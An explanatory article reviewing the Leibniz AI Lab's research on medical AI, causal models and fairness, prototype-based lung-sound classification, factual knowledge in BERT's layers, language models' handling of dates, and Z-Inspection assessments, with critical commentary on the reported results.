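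The team tested this on four tasks, including recognising promoters, the regions where cells begin reading a gene. With only ten training examples per class, the best of three GeneMask versions reached 67.6 per cent accuracy on one promoter task. An existing model, DNABert, reached 60.1 per cent after equally short training with random hiding, and 63.8 per cent after 12 times as many training steps. This comparison somewhat favours GeneMask, because the researchers picked the best version after seeing the results. The basic version scored 62.5 per cent. The benefit mostly shrank with more examples and disappeared on the full data sets. GeneMask is useful mainly where data are scarce, as they often are in medicine.

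Niloy Ganguly of Kharagpur co-wrote *GeneMask* and *IVP-VAE* with researchers at L3S, so the partnership with India led to joint publications. These two papers and the MPM paper compare their methods only with models from 2022 or earlier, so their good results are weak evidence of how the methods would rank against models from 2025 or 2026.

### Twenty-four projects, some about Minecraft

The software list on the Leibniz AI Lab's code page has 24 entries. Twelve deal with medicine or genetics, including clinALL, MPM, IVP-VAE and GeneMask. Others in this group detect irregular heartbeats, search for clinical trials, compress genetic data or let doctors explore signals from intensive-care monitors. One entry, a survey of causal AI, is partly about healthcare.

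The remaining 11 have no medical purpose. Four examine language models' knowledge or skills, and two improve methods for learning by trial and error. One program recognises emotions in speech, and another identifies organisms growing on underwater surfaces. Two generate video game levels, one of them for Minecraft.

Some of this is general research that could later help medicine, and image interpretation was part of the lab's programme from the start. But the work on Minecraft worlds has no obvious use in personalised medicine. Most likely, doctoral students and professors continued their groups' existing research alongside the medical projects and listed the results under the lab's name. They could do that work without waiting for a hospital to release data.

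## What did the lab do to make AI explainable, fair and accountable?

Sandipan Sikdar, a junior professor at the lab, told L3S that because current AI methods have little understanding of cause and effect, they are "fickle", do not transfer to new fields and cannot explain their actions to users.

Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023) developed this argument in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, a survey that cites more than 300 works. In one of their examples, countries where people eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, probably because wealth leads to both. A program could predict prizes from chocolate fairly well, but it would go wrong if chocolate became cheap in a poor country. It also couldn't give a sensible reason for its predictions. A program that relied on home addresses in the same way could treat some people unfairly. Ganguly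 and colleagues conclude that trustworthy AI needs causal models, which describe which variables influence others.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The survey uses a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie that sorts questions into three levels. A made-up example with 200 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill, shows how the levels differ. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones. The drug raises the recovery rate from 80 to 90 per cent in mild cases and from 40 to 50 per cent in severe ones.

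1. **Association.** P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people for whom x holds. Of the 100 patients who took the drug, 82 recovered, compared with 48 of the 100 who did not. The drug seems to add 34 percentage points.
2. **Intervention.** P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of y if someone sets x and then observes z. If doctors gave all 200 patients the drug, 70 per cent would recover. If they gave it to nobody, 60 per cent would. The real effect is ten points, and the rest of the gap arose because doctors mostly chose patients who were likely to recover anyway.
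3. **Counterfactual.** P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. For example, would a woman who took the drug and recovered have recovered without it?

According to Ganguly and colleagues, most of today's machine learning stays on the first level. Data alone are not enough to reach the second. In the example, calculating the correct figure of ten points requires a record of how ill each patient was.

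The survey's chemotherapy example shows why the effect of a treatment on one person is so hard to know. For a patient i with gallbladder cancer that surgeons can remove, the effect of chemotherapy is τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), where Yᵢ(1) is the outcome with chemotherapy and Yᵢ(0) is the outcome without it. The patient either gets chemotherapy or doesn't, so doctors can only ever see one of the two outcomes, however much data the hospital collects.

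Researchers therefore estimate an average effect. If patients are assigned to treatment at random, researchers can compare the treated and untreated groups directly. In hospital records, doctors chose who got the treatment, so researchers often match each treated patient with an untreated one whose recorded features, such as smoking, made them about equally likely to get it. One study in the survey used this method and found that chemotherapy improved survival. But matching can't correct for a feature that nobody recorded. The lab's breast cancer team could also have estimated, at best, an average effect over similar patients.

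### Fair and unfair paths to university

Causal models also allow a more precise definition of fairness. The survey illustrates this with a graph of university admissions, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Race influences an applicant's qualifications, hobbies, address and choice of department, and each of these influences admission. Another arrow runs directly from race to admission.

Ganguly and colleagues call the direct path from race to admission unfair and the path through qualifications fair. Suppose an applicant has a 30 per cent chance of admission but would have a 50 per cent chance if she were of another race. Of the 20-point difference, 12 points come through qualifications and 8 come directly from race. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that race make no difference by any path, so the university would have to remove all 20 points, whereas *path-specific counterfactual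 fairness* would require it to remove only the 8 that come directly from race.

The graph separates the paths, but people still have to decide which ones are fair. If members of one group have lower qualifications because their schools are worse, many would call that path unfair too. The path through the address may also be unfair, because a university could use addresses to discriminate by race without recording anyone's race.

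### What causal models can and can't contribute

According to the survey's conclusions, researchers have changed individual parts of language models and found a small group of components responsible for gender bias. They still do not understand well how such bias arises or how best to counteract it, and they have no standard way to check whether explanations help people. They also lack the data to calculate some measures of fairness, and most fairness methods need all the data in advance.

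A program should be more robust if it relies on features that stay the same everywhere, such as an animal's anatomy rather than the background of the photograph. Ganguly and colleagues consider this approach promising but want tests on a wider range of data sets. Privacy is also at risk when a model fits its training data too closely. The model behaves differently on records it has seen, so an attacker can sometimes work out whether a certain person's record was in the training data. Models based on causal features should reveal less because they generalise better. Most of the research had dealt with only this kind of attack.

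The survey uses "safety" to mean something closer to impact assessment than to preventing dangerous behaviour by very capable AI. Researchers estimate a system's effects on people, society and the environment before its release, then check for them afterwards. One example of such an effect is a surgical robot that increased the complexity and errors it was supposed to reduce. The survey notes that there is no general definition of an impact. It also reports that some explanations of a model's decisions leak information about its training data, so a developer may have to give up some privacy for explainability.

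In healthcare, researchers had mostly used causal methods for interpretability and robustness, and had done little on safety and accountability.

The main objection to this approach is that a causal graph rests on assumptions that researchers often can't check against the data. If two things occur together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both, and more records of the same kind will not always show which. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that in medicine there is often no correct graph to compare a discovered one with. Their answer is to work closely with clinicians. This helps, since a doctor knows that a tumour's size affects the choice of treatment and not the other way round. But doctors can be wrong, and the lab was interested in diseases whose causes nobody fully understands. I would still rather have the assumptions in a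 graph, where a colleague can dispute them, than hidden in a program.

L3S wrote in 2023 that the lab was focusing on developing causal methods, but the only entry on causality in the lab's software list is the survey's collection of data sets and tools. None of the list's 24 entries is a new method for measuring or correcting unfairness. The lab seems to have reviewed other people's work on causality and fairness more than it added to it. NoBIAS, a European project on bias in AI, also funded the survey, so L3S's research on fairness was not confined to the lab.

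### Explaining lung sounds by example

The lab did build new methods for explainability. "An AI model for healthcare should not be a black box," Zhao Ren, the lab's co-coordinator, told L3S. Ren, Nguyen and Nejdl (2021), in *Prototype Learning for Interpretable Respiratory Sound Analysis*, presented PrototypeSound, a program that sorts breathing sounds into four classes: normal, crackles, wheezes, or both crackles and wheezes. It works in four steps:

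1. The program turns four seconds of sound into an image that shows how loud each pitch is at each moment.
2. A neural network reduces the image to a grid of features.
3. The program compares this grid with a prototype of each class, a typical example that it learned in training.
4. It chooses a class on the basis of these similarities.

The comparison with prototypes is part of the calculation, so no other program has to estimate an explanation afterwards. To show a doctor what a prototype represents, the researchers look for the real recording closest to it.

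They used a public collection of 6,898 recorded breaths from 126 people. The table shows the percentage of test-set sounds that each program classified correctly.

| Program | Abnormal sounds | Normal sounds | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 31.12 | 69.20 | 50.16 |
| Basic network without prototypes | 39.42 | 59.72 | 49.57 |
| PrototypeSound, main version | 27.78 | 72.96 | 50.37 |
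| PrototypeSound, alternative version | 44.94 | 55.41 | 50.18 |

Ren and colleagues report that their method outperformed the best earlier ones, but by only 0.21 points. A program that called every sound normal would score 50. The main version also did worse on abnormal sounds than the basic network, which is a serious weakness in a program meant to screen for disease. The alternative version, which compares each part of a recording with the whole prototype, looks more useful, and it also did better on the data reserved for choosing between versions.

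The study shows that a program can use examples to explain its output without losing accuracy on the average score. The researchers did not test the examples with doctors, so the study does not show whether they help them.

### Where a language model keeps its facts

*BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2020), by other researchers at L3S, examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT processes text in 12 successive layers, and earlier researchers had tested only the last one for factual knowledge. The lab lists the study among its work, although the paper does not acknowledge the grant.

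The team gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Germany is ___". Normally only the last layer has a decoder, the part that turns the model's internal numbers into words. The researchers trained a decoder for every layer and left BERT unchanged. They counted how often each decoder's most probable word was correct.

| Type of fact | Correct in the last layer | Correct in at least one layer |
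|---|---|---|
| Places and dates of birth and death | 10% | 15% |
| 41 other relations, such as capitals and languages | 29% | 34% |
| General concepts | 15% | 21% |
| Facts from a question-answering data set | 13% | 20% |

The tenth layer, for instance, correctly gave Philadelphia as Rocky Balboa's birthplace, but the last layer ranked it 26th. The right-hand column somewhat overstates BERT's knowledge, because 12 layers have 12 chances to produce the right answer. An earlier layer did better than the last on only 7 per cent of the 41 relations.

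BERT also lost facts when developers trained it further for a particular task. An extended version of the study, also titled *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021), compared the facts lost and gained in different versions of the model. A version trained to find answers in a text lost 55 per cent of the original BERT's facts and gained new ones equal to 16 per cent. A version trained to rank search results lost 35 per cent and gained 17 per cent. Limited capacity seems to be part of the reason. After the researchers trained BERT on the test facts ten times, it reproduced between 87 and 99 per cent of them, but its error measure for predicting missing words in ordinary text rose by 156 per cent.

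This kind of test belongs to the first level of Pearl's scheme. It shows that researchers can read a fact from a layer, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether the model does, they would have to remove the information and see whether its answers change, as some studies in the lab's survey did.

Later research found similar gaps in larger models. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 questions and collected 1,000 answers to each. They measured knowledge by how often a correct answer ranked above a wrong one. A simple classifier that read the models' internal states did 40 per cent better on average than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and 14 per cent for Meta's Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model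 never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

*Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) suggests that one reason is that middle layers already hold numerical facts that only later layers turn into words. The pattern extends beyond facts. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that at least one middle layer did better than the last layer in nearly every language task tested, by 2 to 16 per cent on average.

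*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) cites BERTnesia as evidence that middle layers capture facts better than the last one. This overstates the finding, since BERT's last layer was competitive on most relations.

### Language models and dates

*Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (Wallat, Jatowt and Anand, 2024), which acknowledges the lab's grant, tested whether language models take account of the date in a question. The team put questions from three data sets to six models. The largest, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, correctly answered 76 per cent of questions about major events but only 31 per cent of those about details in old news.

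The models did up to 35 per cent worse when questions used "three years ago" instead of "in 2018". Two of them could do the subtraction when the researchers asked for it separately, so arithmetic was not the whole problem. When the team replaced the correct years with random ones, text-davinci-003's score fell by 53 per cent. It presumably didn't fall further because the model had made little use of the correct dates.

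The researchers distinguished four kinds of error:

| Error | Example | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal shift | Naming the player who beat Tim Henman at Wimbledon a year later | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| Inertia | Giving Tom Brady's old team after he had moved | 18.8% | 12.7% |
| Invariance | Giving Cristiano Ronaldo the same club in every year | 62.5% | 21.4% |
| Referencing | Failing on "162 years ago" but not on "1859" | 35% | 30% |

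The percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared to find the most common error. The invariance figure, for example, is the share of relations for which a model gave the same answer whatever the year.

A follow-up, *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), found the same weakness in newer models. It ran eight tests on six models, including GPT-4. When questions used relative dates instead of exact years, the models gave 28 to 50 per cent fewer correct answers; for GPT-4 the drop was 30 per cent. Rewording questions in the light of the tests partly remedied the problem, improving results by up to 55 per cent. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that 18 models, some of them large, were unreliable at placing facts in time.

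All six models in the follow-up date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures may not hold for 2026 models. The weakness would matter in a hospital, where patients' records often contain phrases like "two years ago", but neither of Wallat's studies tested medical records.

### Who is responsible?

The lab's researchers asked who should be responsible for a mistake, a question that better methods do not settle. They also asked whose ethical judgements should count, and what "trustworthy" means for a machine when people normally place trust in other people. L3S published these questions but no answers. Cameron Pierson, the lab's other co-coordinator, said they wanted to explore them with developers and clinicians, with a focus on patients.

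To work on such matters, the researchers set up a Trustworthy AI Lab within the Leibniz AI Lab, which brought together several L3S projects. One of its main interests was Z-Inspection, a procedure for assessing a particular AI system. The University of Innsbruck's *Departement of Theory and Future of Law open a Trustworthy AI Lab* describes its central element as the discussion of ethical problems through realistic scenarios. Inspectors use the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group as their standard. An inspection has three phases, which PrototypeSound can illustrate, although this is an invented case:

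1. **Set-up.** The organisers assemble a team of, say, lung doctors, computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists, and check for conflicts of interest. They agree with the developers on what to examine, such as the use of the program in a telephone app.
2. **Assessment.** The team describes how people would use the app. A woman might record her breathing at home, get the result "normal" and decide not to see a doctor. The team checks the developers' claims against the evidence and finds that the program classifies only 28 per cent of abnormal sounds correctly. It then relates each problem to the European guidelines.
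3. **Resolution.** The team discusses the problems with the developers and recommends what to do. Here it might advise them not to let the app tell anyone that they are healthy.

In a pilot project from May 2022 to January 2023, an inspection team assessed a program that the Dutch province of Friesland used to map heathland from satellite images. Another team inspected a program that scores lung damage in Covid-19 patients. Elisabeth Hildt, one of the lab's visiting professors, co-wrote the reports on both inspections.

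Hildt also spoke at the first World Z-Inspection Conference, which brought about 50 experts to Venice on 10 and 11 March 2023. L3S's *Prof. Elisabeth Hildt and Dr. Johannes Winter discussed trustworthy AI* reports that she stressed the responsibility of researchers, developers and politicians to make AI benefit individuals and society. Her criteria were human autonomy, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination. Winter, who also represented L3S at the conference, sat on the supervisory board of the Z-Inspection initiative, so L3S was not a neutral judge when it called the method "reliable and robust".

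The lab planned two symposia for the rest of 2023, one in May on law and ethics in AI and biomedicine, and one in September on AI and medicine.

The lab probably never completed an inspection of its own. L3S names no system that it inspected, and Innsbruck's list of reports includes none credited to Hannover. Hildt worked on the Friesland pilot and the Covid-19 assessment, but before or around the time she arrived in Hannover, so her work doesn't show that the lab carried out either one.

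The Trustworthy AI Lab may have continued after the Leibniz AI Lab, which created it, closed. Innsbruck still lists it among the initiative's affiliated labs, on a page that must postdate the closure because it cites a report from April 2024. The listing is weak evidence of continuing work, though, since an affiliation can easily stay on such a list after the people have moved on.
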